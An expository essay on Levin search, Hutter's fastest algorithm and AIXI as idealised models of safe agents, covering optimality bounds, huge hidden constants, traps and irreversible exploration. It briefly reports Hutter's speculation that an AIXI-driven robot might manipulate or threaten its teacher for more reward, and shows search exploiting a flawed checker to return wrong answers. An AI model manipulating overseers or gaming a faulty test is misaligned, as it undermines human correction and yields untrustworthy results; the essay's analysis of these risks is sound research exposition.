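# Universal search and resource-bounded optimality as models of safe general agents

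## Programs, time and what it means for an agent to be optimal

Universal search, which Leonid Levin described in 1973, solves problems by running every possible program, each for a share of the computing time, until one produces an answer that passes a test. If answers to a problem are quick to check, universal search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best program for that problem, even if nobody has found that program, though the factor is usually enormous. Marcus Hutter later constructed a related algorithm for all well-defined problems, as well as AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act in a world it does not know.

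Universal search and its relatives are of interest to AI safety as limiting cases. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of reasoning about machines far more capable than people: extrapolating upwards from present systems, or working downwards from a theoretical ideal, for which they use AIXI. They concede a wide gap between the theory and current practice, and compare it with the gap between thermodynamics and the design of a combustion engine. But thermodynamic limits apply to every engine, whereas it is much less clear which properties of universal search and its relatives carry over to machines that people can build and which are artefacts of unlimited time.

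### Programs as strings of bits

All of these constructions start from a universal machine U, a fixed computer that can run any program. A laptop is roughly such a machine, except that its memory is finite. A program p is a string of zeros and ones, l(p) is its length in bits, and U(p, x) is the output of U when it runs p on input x.

The shortest programs for a task on two machines differ in length by at most a constant, because a program written for one machine will run on the other if a fixed-size interpreter is put in front of it. Theorists usually disregard this constant, but it can be significant. If a program's weight halves with every extra bit, a 1,000-bit interpreter can change the weight by a factor of 2^1000. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

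Suppose each program p receives a share 2^(-l(p)) of the machine's time. If every bit string counted as a program, the 2^n strings of length n would each receive 2^(-n) of the time, so the strings of any single length would use all of it and leave none for the rest. A prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another, avoids this problem. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code, and their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to 1.

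By the Kraft inequality, the shares in any prefix-free code sum to at most 1. If we toss a fair coin forever and write down the bits, the chance that the sequence begins with a given program p is 2^(-l(p)), which is p's share. The sequence cannot begin with two different programs from the code, because one of them would then be the beginning of the other. The shares are therefore the probabilities of mutually exclusive events, so they sum to at most 1.

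### Interleaving

A machine that ran its programs one after another would get stuck on the first one that never stops, and no general procedure can identify all such programs in advance. Universal search avoids this by running many programs in turn, a few steps each. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a simple schedule due to Li and Vitányi. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second one of the remaining steps, and so on, so that program k gets one step in 2^k. The order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. If the tenth program needs 1,000 steps, it finishes after about a million steps of the machine, whatever the other programs do.

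Levin search allocates running time according to program length. Allocating it by position in a list would give the thousandth program only a 2^(-1000) share. A suitable code needs no more than about 2·log₂(k) bits for program k, which is 20 bits for the thousandth program and gives it a share of about one in a million. The idea is evidently easy to rediscover. According to *Cognitive Tech from Algorithmic Information Theory*, a list of aphorisms, "Every meta-cognition enthusiast reinvents Levin/Hutter search, usually with added epicycles."

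### What an asymptotic guarantee leaves out

Theorems about running time mostly use asymptotic notation. Let n be the size of the input, for example its length in bits. An algorithm takes time O(n log n) if, for some constant c, its running time stays below c·n·log n for all sufficiently large n. The notation leaves out c, the point at which n becomes large enough, and any additive constant, meaning a fixed number of extra steps regardless of input size. Hutter, whose own algorithm has a vast additive constant, warns that the notation can mislead badly, since 10^42 is O(1).

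Multiplication of whole numbers shows how much this can matter. The Schönhage–Strassen method, which takes time O(n log n log log n), is a good choice for numbers with tens of thousands of digits. Fürer's algorithm is asymptotically faster. But *How fast can you multiply really big numbers?*, a blog post with some back-of-the-envelope arithmetic, says Schönhage–Strassen is faster for all numbers of fewer than 2^64 bits. It estimates that a billion dollars of memory would hold about 2^57 bits, 1/128 of what is needed to store a number of 2^64 bits.

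Harvey and van der Hoeven, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, went further and removed the factor log log n, which confirmed a conjecture from 1971. That factor grows so slowly that it is only about 8 for a number with as many bits as there are atoms in the observable universe, about 10^80. Even at that size, the new method is faster only if its hidden constant is less than about eight times the old one. Henry (2025) puts the scale at which it becomes faster above 2^(1729^12), where the exponent alone has 39 digits. Lemire (2019) objected that an expression like O(n log n) is not a speed. The theorem still settled what is possible in principle, but it has no practical use for multiplying numbers.

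The same caution applies to universal search. Under length-based sharing, a 100-bit program gets about one step in 10^30. This slowdown does not grow with the size of the input, so it too counts as a constant.

### Agents, environments and value

An agent keeps acting over time, unlike an algorithm that multiplies two numbers and stops. At each time step t it chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that maps the history to the next action (or to probabilities over actions), and an environment maps the history and the latest action to probabilities over observations and rewards. Both can be programs. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes them as two machines joined by tapes, so that each machine's output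 is the other's input. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot access.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) allows any environment whose probabilities a program can compute, however strange. In one example, the agent sees nothing and earns a reward of 1 only when its action is the word "prime" or "composite", whichever correctly describes the number of the current time step. Unlike a video game, these environments do not restart when things go badly.

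To compare policies, the theory needs a single number for a whole stream of future rewards. It multiplies the reward at step k by a discount γ_k, chosen so that the discounts have a finite sum. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, from the history h before step t, is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

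The value of a policy is the expected discounted reward from now on, divided by the total remaining discount. Without the division, the value of every policy would shrink to zero over time, and comparing policies in the limit would be meaningless. The discount also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. With γ_k = 0.99^k, the next 460 or so steps carry 99 percent of the weight.

Value depends on the history, and an agent counts as asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best still attainable from its current situation. After a disaster, the best attainable value is low too, so an agent can meet this definition even when its situation is terrible.

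### AIXI

If an agent knew its environment, finding the best policy would be a matter of calculation. AIXI covers the case where it does not. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines its action in cycle k of a lifetime of m cycles as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-l(q)}$$

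The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a candidate environment, a program that takes the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum runs over every q that reproduces the history so far and then produces one particular future, weighting each by 2^(-l(q)). These weights are AIXI's prior. The square bracket contains the total reward in that future. The other sums average over possible futures, and the maxima select the best action at each step. Sums and maxima alternate because a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then.

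Suppose that one cycle remains and that only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter has eight times the weight. If the shorter program gives a reward for pressing the left button and the longer one gives a reward for pressing the right, AIXI presses left unless the reward on the right is more than eight times as large. AIXI learns by elimination, since a program that contradicts the history drops out of the sum. It has no separate term for exploration. Genewein and colleagues explain that it explores only when its current beliefs imply that the information will raise its later reward.

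AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may well do better in any single environment.

No program can compute AIXI. The last sum runs over infinitely many programs, including ones that compute forever without producing their next output. Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, which would mean that a program could print guesses that eventually settle on the right action, though without any signal that they have settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later proved that AIXI with an infinite discounted future is not even limit-computable under the usual definition of value. One obstacle is that it is hard to establish that two actions are equally good, even though choosing between them would then be trivial. Another is that the usual definition in effect conditions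 on the agent's surviving forever. With a recursive definition of value, an agent that only has to come within a small margin of the best is limit-computable.

Because AIXI is not computable, none of its candidate environments contains AIXI. It therefore cannot represent itself as part of the world that other things might alter or damage, which is a serious gap in a model of safe agents. Genewein and colleagues report a recent extension of the theory that addresses this problem.

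### Trying programs and trying actions

Universal search tries many programs. When one turns out to be useless, the machine stops it, clears its memory and carries on. The failure wastes some time, but the schedule sets a limit on that time in advance, and this limit makes the guarantees of universal search provable. When an agent tries actions in the world, the harm from a failure has no such limit. For example, a step off a cliff takes no longer than any other step, but it can destroy the agent.

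A computer can completely reverse what happens in a physics simulation by restoring a saved state. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for robot learning without resets, uses this to test whether a simulated robot can recover from a given state. The software saves the entire state, including velocities and points of contact, runs recovery routines from it, and then restores the saved state exactly. A failed attempt does not prove that recovery is impossible, so the verdicts depend on how good the routines are. Nobody can restore a real workshop this exactly. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, which presents a later variant of universal search, acknowledges this difficulty. The method can design movements for a simulated robot arm, but when the same algorithm controls a physical robot, it may be impossible to reset the robot as precisely as backtracking requires.

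Abram Demski made a similar distinction in *Selection vs Control*. In selection, every option is available at any time, each trial gives feedback, and only the final output matters. In control, the system follows exactly one path, and each decision affects which options remain. *Control vs Selection* illustrates selection with comparing a few blueprints before building a house, and control with simply starting to build. Many systems do both. A chess program examines many moves and then plays one, and AIXI searches through imagined futures before taking one real action. Demski points out that such a search can do only as well as the world model it uses.

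Demski's distinction, however, doesn't quite match the one between reversible and irreversible choices. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds wins or loses real money on every pull, so Demski classes the problem as control. Yet no pull takes a machine away, and a gambler who has chosen badly can always switch. A trap, which is a situation from which the agent can never return to good outcomes, is a harder case.

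Much of the theory of learning agents excludes traps by assumption. The usual assumption is ergodicity, under which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. In such a world, as Cohen and colleagues put it, there is no real danger, because the agent can recover from every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), object that most physical systems would break before they had explored to any reasonable extent. Without ergodicity, the agent faces what *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) presents as the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or to permanent disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. More computing time does not help, because the agent can only find out where the action leads by acting.

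### Three questions for each construction

Some constructions divide their time among candidate programs according to program length. Others spend time searching for proofs, or use earlier problems to guide the search.

Hutter left mostly open whether AIXI would explore dangerously or seek power, meaning roughly the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from its present state. He imagined a robot with an AIXI brain let loose in society. He thought the robot would likely improve itself, listed manipulating or threatening its teacher for more reward among the behaviours to consider, and described many such questions as essentially unexplored.

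An optimality guarantee may be meaningless in practice because it involves a constant too large for any computer, holds only in the limit with no bound on how long that takes, or relies on an assumption that the real world does not satisfy, such as the absence of traps.

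## Levin search: every program gets a share of the time

Some problems are hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. Finding the indefinite integral of x·e^(x²) takes some skill, but anyone can check a candidate answer by differentiating it. A proof may take mathematicians decades to find, yet a computer can check it quickly once it is written out in full. In each case we have an instance x and want some y that passes a known test, called the checker. Levin search works on any problem of this form.

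### Where the method came from

Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) is best known for its first theorem, which concerns six "universal" search problems. A fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every search problem with a fast checker. Stephen Cook independently reached a similar result, and the subject is now called NP-completeness. Universal search comes from the second theorem, in which Levin stated that every search problem with a fast checker has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and an added term polynomially related to the length of the input.

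The paper doesn't describe the algorithm. Trakhtenbrot (1984), a mathematician who recalled Levin's 1972 lecture in Novosibirsk, thought this omission was perhaps one reason the second theorem attracted so little attention. Researchers in Novosibirsk never saw Levin's version, so Sazonov published his own in 1980. Levin described the method in a few lines of *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984), where he credited Leonard Adleman with related ideas.

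Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of prediction by program length in the 1960s, proposed an artificial intelligence system that would store all its knowledge in a probability distribution over candidate solutions and search them using Levin's procedure. He presented much of the paper describing it, *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (reissued online in 2013), at a workshop in August 1984.

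### The algorithm and its bound

In the simplest version, all programs run side by side and program p receives a fraction 2^(-l(p)) of the steps. Let t⁺(p, x) be the number of steps that p needs to produce a solution to x, plus the steps needed to check it. After N steps of the whole search, p has received N·2^(-l(p)) of them. The search therefore ends, at the latest, when this number reaches t⁺(p, x), which gives

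$$N \;\le\; 2^{l(p)}\cdot t^{+}(p,x).$$

This holds for every program that solves the instance, so we can choose the one with the smallest right-hand side. We don't need to know which program that is or how long it runs. If another program produces a correct answer earlier, the search ends earlier.

Running infinitely many programs side by side is awkward on a real computer. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a sequential version, which works in phases with a budget T that doubles each time:

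```
T := 2
repeat
    for each program p with l(p) ≤ log2(T):
        run p on x, and check any output,
            for at most T · 2^(-l(p)) steps in total
        if the output passes the checker:
            return it and stop
    T := 2 · T
```

Each phase starts every program again from the beginning. This wastes some work, but the computer doesn't have to store the state of every unfinished program.

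By the Kraft inequality, the shares 2^(-l(p)) sum to at most 1, so a phase with budget T takes at most T steps. Program p succeeds in the first phase where its allowance T·2^(-l(p)) is at least t⁺(p, x). Because the budget doubles each phase, T is then less than 2·2^(l(p))·t⁺(p, x). The phases up to and including this one take at most 2 + 4 + … + T steps, which is less than 2T, so the total is less than 4·2^(l(p))·t⁺(p, x).

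Chedid, following Solomonoff, states the bound with a factor of 2 instead of 4. The proof for 2 assumes the successful program uses up its last allowance exactly. If the program just misses finishing in one phase, it has to wait for the next phase, which is twice as long, and the factor can approach 4. Neither figure includes the time spent listing the programs and switching between them.

### Two programs compared, and a longer one

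Suppose that a 10-bit program solves an instance in 1,000 steps, including the check, and a 20-bit program solves it in 10. The search takes 2^10 × 1,000 steps, or about 1.02 million, to reach a solution through the first program, and 2^20 × 10, or about 10.5 million, through the second. It therefore reaches a solution about ten times sooner through the slower program. Each extra bit halves a program's share of the time, so the 20-bit program would have to be 1,024 times faster than the 10-bit program to match it, and it is only 100 times faster.

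In the version with phases, the first program finishes when the budget reaches 2^20, which gives it 1,024 steps. The 20-bit program gets one step in that phase. The search ends after at most about 2.1 million steps, including the earlier phases.

But ten bits is too short for almost any useful program. For a program of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary text, the factor is 2^1000, about 10^301. A computer performing 10^18 steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed roughly 2^118 steps by now, so no program much longer than 118 bits, about 15 characters, would have run for even one step. According to *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), the remedy is learning, because a system with experience of similar problems can encode a useful program in fewer bits. A later section covers methods that do this.

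Levin search is also never much worse than trying every possible answer. For any answer of n bits, a program only slightly longer than the answer can print it. That program's factor is therefore not much larger than 2^n, the number of possible answers. The guarantee becomes interesting when one short program solves every instance of a problem, because the factor then stays the same as the instances grow.

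### SIMPLE and SEARCH

Li and Vitányi compared two schedules they called SIMPLE and SEARCH. SIMPLE is the schedule from the previous section, in which the kth program on a list gets one step in 2^k. Hutter gives its running time as at most 2^k·t⁺ + 2^(k-1), where t⁺ is the time that program k takes to run and have its output checked. SEARCH works in phases and shares time by program length, much like the pseudocode above. With a compact code for the programs, the factor multiplying t⁺ grows like k² instead of 2^k.

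SIMPLE and SEARCH have the same asymptotic running time, although Li and Vitányi suggested that SIMPLE is far worse as k grows. Hutter noticed that SEARCH is itself a program, so it is somewhere on SIMPLE's list. If it is program number 300, SIMPLE gives it one step in every 2^300, and so solves every problem at most about 2^300 times more slowly than SEARCH does. This factor doesn't depend on k or on the problem. Hutter still recommends SEARCH in practice because the factor is so large.

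By the same argument, Levin search is at most a constant factor slower than any cleverer method that a computer can run, because that method is one of the programs in the search. This guarantee is weaker evidence of good design than it appears, since even SIMPLE has it.

### Levin complexity

Taking the logarithm of 2^(l(p))·t turns the product into the sum l(p) + log₂ t. The smallest value of this sum, over all programs that output a string y, is the Levin complexity of y:

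$$Kt(y)=\min_{p}\{\,l(p)+\log_2 t \;:\; U(p)=y \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\,\}.$$

In the example above, the 10-bit program scores about 20.0 and the 20-bit program about 23.3. The difference of 3.3 bits corresponds to the tenfold difference in search time. For a search problem, the programs also receive the instance x, and t includes the time for checking. Levin search then tries the possible answers roughly in order of increasing Kt. As Trakhtenbrot points out, this is still exhaustive search, which Soviet mathematicians called *perebor* and had long hoped to prove unavoidable. The improvement comes from the order in which it tries the answers.

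Kt is a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string, however long that program takes. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print the string. Kt can be computed, because a program that prints y gives an upper limit on Kt(y), and only finitely many combinations of program and running time score lower, so a computer can try them all.

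*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) tests AI systems with questions about sequences and estimates each question's difficulty by its Kt, using a language model in place of the universal machine. A program is then a prompt, its length is the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's probabilities, and its running time is the number of tokens the model processes. Twelve language models tended to do worse on questions with a higher Kt (rank correlation -0.79).

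### What follows for P versus NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, which means within n^c steps for some fixed c once the input size n is large enough. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with true-or-false variables has an assignment of values that makes it true. Checking an assignment is easy, but no known method finds one quickly for every satisfiable formula.

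Suppose that P = NP. Then some program can decide satisfiability in polynomial time, and another program, q, can use it to find a satisfying assignment by settling the variables one at a time. For any satisfiable formula, Levin search finds an assignment in less than 4·2^(l(q)) times the running time of q plus the time for one check. Both times are polynomial, and 2^(l(q)) does not depend on the formula, so Levin search, an algorithm we can already write down, finds solutions of satisfiable formulas in polynomial time.

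Chedid writes that Levin's algorithm would provide polynomial-time solutions once somebody has proved that P = NP. But the search would run in polynomial time if P = NP were true, even if nobody ever proved it. It could still be useless in practice, because a q of 1,000 bits would again slow it by a factor of 10^301.

The guarantee covers only formulas that have a solution. On an unsatisfiable formula, no output passes the checker, and the search runs forever. If we knew the length of q and a polynomial limit on its running time, we could stop the search after the corresponding number of steps and conclude that no solution exists. Without these numbers, failing to find a solution after any number of steps doesn't show that the formula is unsatisfiable. Trakhtenbrot mentions that Juris Hartmanis promoted the question, open at the time, of whether some algorithm is optimal on both satisfiable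 and unsatisfiable formulas.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, though most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP. If they are right, no program, including Levin search, finds solutions to all satisfiable formulas in polynomial time. Levin search would still take at most a constant factor longer than any program that does find them.

### Why time should follow prior weight

Levin search gives each program time in proportion to its prior weight. Solomonoff justified this with a theorem about gambling. Suppose a casino offers several independent bets with the same large prize, each of which you can make only once. You minimise your expected spending before you win by taking the bets in order of their probability of winning divided by their cost, highest first. For example, suppose one bet costs $10 and wins half the time, while another costs $1 and wins one time in ten.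 If you start with the $1 bet, you expect to spend $1 plus 0.9 × $10, which is $10, before you win or run out of bets. In the other order, you expect to spend $10.50.

In a search, the time t needed to generate and test a candidate replaces the price of a bet, and p is now the candidate's probability of being correct. The ideal order is by decreasing p/t. We rarely know t before running a candidate, but the doubling budget means we don't have to predict it. A phase with budget T completes exactly those candidates for which t/p is at most T, so the search goes through them in approximately the right order.

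Solomonoff concluded that the method is within a factor of 2 of the fastest possible search if the probability distribution contains all the information available for solving the problem, and if running a candidate is the only way to learn how long it takes. With the worst-case count above, the factor is again 4. He warned that this does not mean most of AI is solved, because someone first has to put all the relevant knowledge into the distribution.

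Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, turned this kind of near-optimality into a definition. Let P(p) be the prior weight of program p and t(p) the time to run and test it. A search method is *n-bias-optimal* if, given any total time T_max, it solves every problem that has a solution p with

$$t(p)\;\le\;\frac{P(p)\,T_{\max}}{n}.$$

By the count above, Levin search in phases satisfies this definition with n = 4. The definition includes the weight P(p) explicitly, so readers can see both the large constant and that the method is near-optimal only relative to the prior. If the prior gives the right program a weight of 2^(-1000), a bias-optimal search may take 2^1000 times as long as that program.

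The rule allocates time by a program's length, which serves as a measure of its initial plausibility, and ignores its progress. Two programs of equal length get equal time even if one has nearly found the answer and the other is printing zeros.

Searching for a whole solution at once can take far more computation than searching for its parts. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, considers a task with two parts, where the agent can observe how well it is doing on each. If each part needs a 20-bit program, two separate searches involve about 2^20 + 2^20 possibilities, or 2 million. A search for both programs at once involves 2^40, or about a trillion. A program run by Levin search can use the feedback to solve the parts one after the other, but the search must first find that program, and each bit needed to encode this strategy halves the program's share of the time.

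The search as a whole also has no reason to seek power, because its schedule is fixed in advance. It does not model the world or compare futures where it has more computing time with futures where it has less. Some of the programs it runs might do both, and a later section covers that possibility.

### Why the checker has to be fast

A program's output can be anything, so the search must check every candidate. The checking time is multiplied by 2^(l(p)) along with the running time. If one check takes an hour, the search can take up to 1,024 hours, or about 43 days, even if a 10-bit program finds the answer instantly.

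Levin search doesn't suit problems where checking an answer takes as long as finding it, or where it is unclear what a check would consist of. Hutter lists three examples: matrix multiplication, the yes-or-no version of satisfiability, and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The yes-or-no version doesn't fit because a bare "no" gives a checker nothing to test. Hutter's fastest algorithm, the subject of the next section, searches for proofs that a program is correct instead of checking its answers.

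The method also works for problems where answers are better or worse instead of right or wrong. Solomonoff's example is designing, within six months, a car that meets certain specifications at minimum cost. A program scores each candidate, and the search returns the best one it has found when time runs out. The scoring program replaces the checker and must also be fast.

### Searching for policies when chance plays a part

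A checker can verify an integral with one test, but a policy for a card game can win or lose by luck, so a single trial is weak evidence of how good it is. Hernández-Orallo adapts Levin search to this case. The search still tries short policies first and doubles its budget, but each policy uses its allowance for repeated trials. It passes if its average score is high enough, at a chosen level of confidence.

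The number of trials depends on how variable the scores are and how close their average is to the threshold. If the scores have standard deviation σ and average r̂, and the threshold is θ, the number needed is approximately

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{z^2\sigma^2}{(\hat r-\theta)^2},$$

where z is about 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Take a policy that scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.4, about 96 trials are enough. With a threshold of 0.49 it takes about 9,600, and with a threshold of exactly 0.5 no number is enough. The search cost becomes 2^(l(p)) times the steps per trial times the number of trials. For a 10-bit policy that needs 200 steps per trial, 96 trials raise the cost from about 200,000 steps to about 20 million.

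Another problem is that the search tests so many policies that some bad ones can pass by luck. If each bad policy has one chance in 1,000 of passing, about ten out of 10,000 will pass. Hernández-Orallo notes that a bad policy that passes ends the search, while a good policy that fails by bad luck gets another chance in the next phase. His version therefore runs extra trials, for instance 30, before it accepts a policy.

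Even then, the search is certain to end only if its target is attainable. Hernández-Orallo proves that it ends when a best average score exists, some computable policy achieves it, and the search is given that score. If the target is too high, the search never ends.

The trials may also affect one another. As Hernández-Orallo points out, animals and some AI systems carry the effects of one trial into the next, because nobody can return them to their initial state. On a physical robot, Levin search would run nearly every short policy until its time allowance ran out, including policies that drive the robot down the stairs. The bound counts only steps, so a policy that destroys the robot within three steps counts as a very small failure. Levin search would therefore explore dangerously if it were used to act in the world.

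### The search accepts whatever passes

Levin search returns the first output that passes the checker, and it has no other test of correctness. Suppose a programmer wants the integral of x·e^(x²) but writes a checker that compares derivatives only at x = 0 and x = 1. The correct answer, e^(x²)/2, passes. The wrong answer e·x²/2 also passes, because its derivative, e·x, equals 0 at x = 0 and e at x = 1, as x·e^(x²) does. The search returns whichever passing expression a program produces first under the schedule.

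When the test is faulty, Levin search often favors a wrong answer, because a program that only passes the test may be shorter than one that solves the problem. If the program for the wrong answer is ten bits shorter and equally fast, it gets about 1,000 times as much computing time. A larger time budget doesn't help, because the search stops once the wrong answer passes. The theorem still holds, since it limits only the time needed to pass the test.

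A checker can also be accurate on every case tested so far and still lead to a policy that does badly later. Schmidhuber describes an agent that may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial n the left box contains 100n Swiss francs and the right box contains 2^n, but the agent doesn't know this. The left box is the better choice in each of the first nine trials, so a search that tests policies on those trials will correctly find that opening the left box works best in them. In the tenth trial the left box contains 1,000 francs and the right box 1,024, and the right box remains the better choice in every later trial.

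## Hutter's fastest algorithm for all well-defined problems

Levin search needs a fast checker, and it can take 2^(l(p)) times as long as the best program p. *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (Hutter, 2000) describes an algorithm, M, that avoids both drawbacks. Hutter published an extended version two years later. The user supplies a program p* that computes the right answer but may be very slow, or only a formal specification of the answer. M searches for faster programs together with proofs that they always give the same output as p*.

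Suppose p* adds the whole numbers from 1 to x one at a time, which takes about x steps. Another program computes x(x+1)/2, which takes a few hundred steps when x is a million. A proof by induction shows that the two programs agree for every x. Once M finds this proof, it can use the faster program without checking individual answers.

M compares programs by upper limits on their running time, which are often much quicker to compute than the answer itself. It can therefore give most of the machine's time to one program, instead of running them all to find out which is fast.

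### Three processes side by side

On an input x, M runs three processes in parallel:

```
shared: L := empty list;  t_fast := infinity;  p_fast := p*

A (10% of the time): go through all proofs, shortest first.
    If a proof establishes that p always agrees with p*
    and never takes longer than t allows, add (p, t) to L.

B (10%): compute t(x) for all pairs (p, t) in L side by side,
    giving each pair a share 2^(-l(p)-l(t)).
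    If t(x) < t_fast, set t_fast := t(x) and p_fast := p.

C (80%): for k = 1, 2, 4, 8, ...
    run p_fast on x for k steps.
    If it finishes, print its output and stop everything.
```

Each t is a program that computes a limit on the running time of p. For the school method of multiplying two n × n matrices, t could read n from the input and return 2n³, which takes far less time than multiplying the matrices. B is a small Levin search over such limits. C starts by running p* and doesn't wait for A or B. C's output is correct if the formal system A uses proves no false statements.

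In the example with x = 1,000,000, suppose that p* takes a million steps and the formula takes 400. Suppose also that B outputs the formula's time limit after M has run for 10,000 steps, which is extremely optimistic. By then C has taken 8,000 steps and is partway through a run of 4,096. It finishes that run without a result, switches to the formula for the next run, and prints the answer 400 steps later. M takes about 10,700 steps in total, compared with about 2.6 million without the formula.

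### The theorem and its factor of 5

Let t_p(x) be a proven limit on the running time of p, and let time_{t_p}(x) be the number of steps it takes to compute that limit. Hutter proved that for every program p that is provably equivalent to p*,

$$\mathrm{time}_{M}(x)\;\le\;5\cdot t_p(x)+d_p\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p ,$$

where d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. Nobody has to know p, its time limit or the proof in advance.

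The factor of 5 comes from process C. Once B has computed the limit for p, C's runs last 1, 2, 4, 8, ... steps, and the first run longer than t_p(x) lasts at most 2·t_p(x) steps. The runs up to and including that one total less than 4·t_p(x) steps. C gets 80 percent of the machine's time, so the total time is at most 4/0.8 = 5 times t_p(x).

The limit for p may also arrive late, at time T_B, during a long run of a slower program. C must finish that run before switching to p. If the next run is long enough for p to finish, M stops by time 4·T_B; otherwise, the calculation in the previous paragraph applies. The total time is therefore at most the larger of 4·T_B and 5·t_p(x).

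T_B depends on how long A takes to find the proof and how long B then takes to compute the limit. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) strings of up to l bits. A can check whether one of them is a valid proof in O(l²) steps, by looking for the earlier formulas from which each formula follows. B needs 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) times as many steps as it takes to compute the limit for p alone. Each process has a tenth of the machine, which multiplies its time by 10, and the factor of 4 turns this into 40:

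$$d_p=40\cdot 2^{\,l(p)+l(t_p)},\qquad c_p=40\cdot 2^{\,l(\mathrm{proof}(p))+1}\cdot O\big(l(\mathrm{proof}(p))^2\big).$$

The exponential factor from Levin search remains, but it now multiplies the time to compute a limit instead of the time to run the program. If the limit is a formula like 2n³, the time to compute it becomes negligible as n grows.

Giving C a larger share of the machine can reduce Hutter's factor of 5 to just above 4, but no lower. A different rule for C brings the factor close to 1. Under this rule, C runs its current program without restarts and switches only if B outputs a limit lower than the number of steps the current program may still need. Once B has output the limit for p, C never has more than t_p(x) steps left. M then finishes by T_B + t_p(x)/0.8, so the factor is 1.25, and it approaches 1 as C's share approaches 100 percent. The bound still includes the additive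 time for finding the proof.

### How large the constants are

If the constant hidden in O(l²) is 1, c_p for a 1,000-bit proof is 40 × 2^1001 × 10^6, or about 10^309 steps. A fast computer running since the Big Bang could have completed about 2^118 steps, enough for process A to go through all proofs of up to about 100 bits, or roughly a dozen characters.

Formal proofs of interesting results are much longer than 1,000 bits. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, Go Check Yourself (2026) used Lean, a language for computer-verifiable proofs, to rebuild and check a recent proof about matrix multiplication. The proof is 257,771 lines long, and one part of it is 7,357,998 bytes, or about 59 million bits. A more compact encoding would shorten it considerably, but even at a hundredth of that length, the number of candidate proofs would have about 177,000 digits.

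Hutter suggested replacing the blind enumeration with a better theorem prover. This is more realistic now than in 2002, because AI produced the proof that Go Check Yourself examined. A prover that misses some proofs would invalidate the theorem, but M could give the prover half of A's time and continue the enumeration with the other half. The guarantee would still hold, with c_p doubled.

Hutter's other suggestion, "holographic" proofs, looks less promising. A computer can check such proofs by reading only small parts of them, and Hutter hoped they would reduce c_p and d_p to their logarithms. But faster checking would shrink only the factor l² in c_p. It wouldn't reduce the factor 2^(l+1), which is the number of candidates, or d_p, which doesn't involve checking proofs.

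If every useful proof has at least 1,000 bits, then on any input that p* can handle on a real computer, C will finish running p* before A finds such a proof. In practice, M is then just p* slowed by a factor of up to 3.75, because C keeps restarting the program and A and B use a fifth of the time. However, the search in A doesn't depend on x, so a version of M that saves its progress incurs c_p only once across all inputs.

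### Blum's speed-up theorem

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some computable functions have no fastest program. For every program that computes such a function, there is another that is, for instance, exponentially faster on all but finitely many inputs. There is a still faster program than that one, and so on forever. The programs in this sequence keep getting longer, and no algorithm can generate the sequence.

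M is compatible with Blum's theorem because it excludes programs without a correctness proof, even though some of them are correct and much faster. Since M is itself a program for the function, Blum's theorem implies that there is an exponentially faster program, q. Suppose the formal system could prove that q agrees with p*. Hutter's theorem would then cover q, if necessary with q's own running time as its time limit, and M could be slower than q by at most a constant factor and an additive constant. That contradicts the exponential gap, so the system cannot prove q correct.

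Hutter considers this restriction rather weak for well-specified problems, such as solving a combinatorial puzzle or computing the digits of π, because people who invent algorithms for them usually prove that the algorithms work. Time limits can be a bigger obstacle. The only known way to find out how long some programs will take is to run them and count the steps. Hutter's example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. M can use the step count as the limit, but then time_{t_p}(x) is about as large as the running time of p, and M may take 5 + d_p times as long as p. For a 100-bit program, d_p is more than 5 × 10^31.

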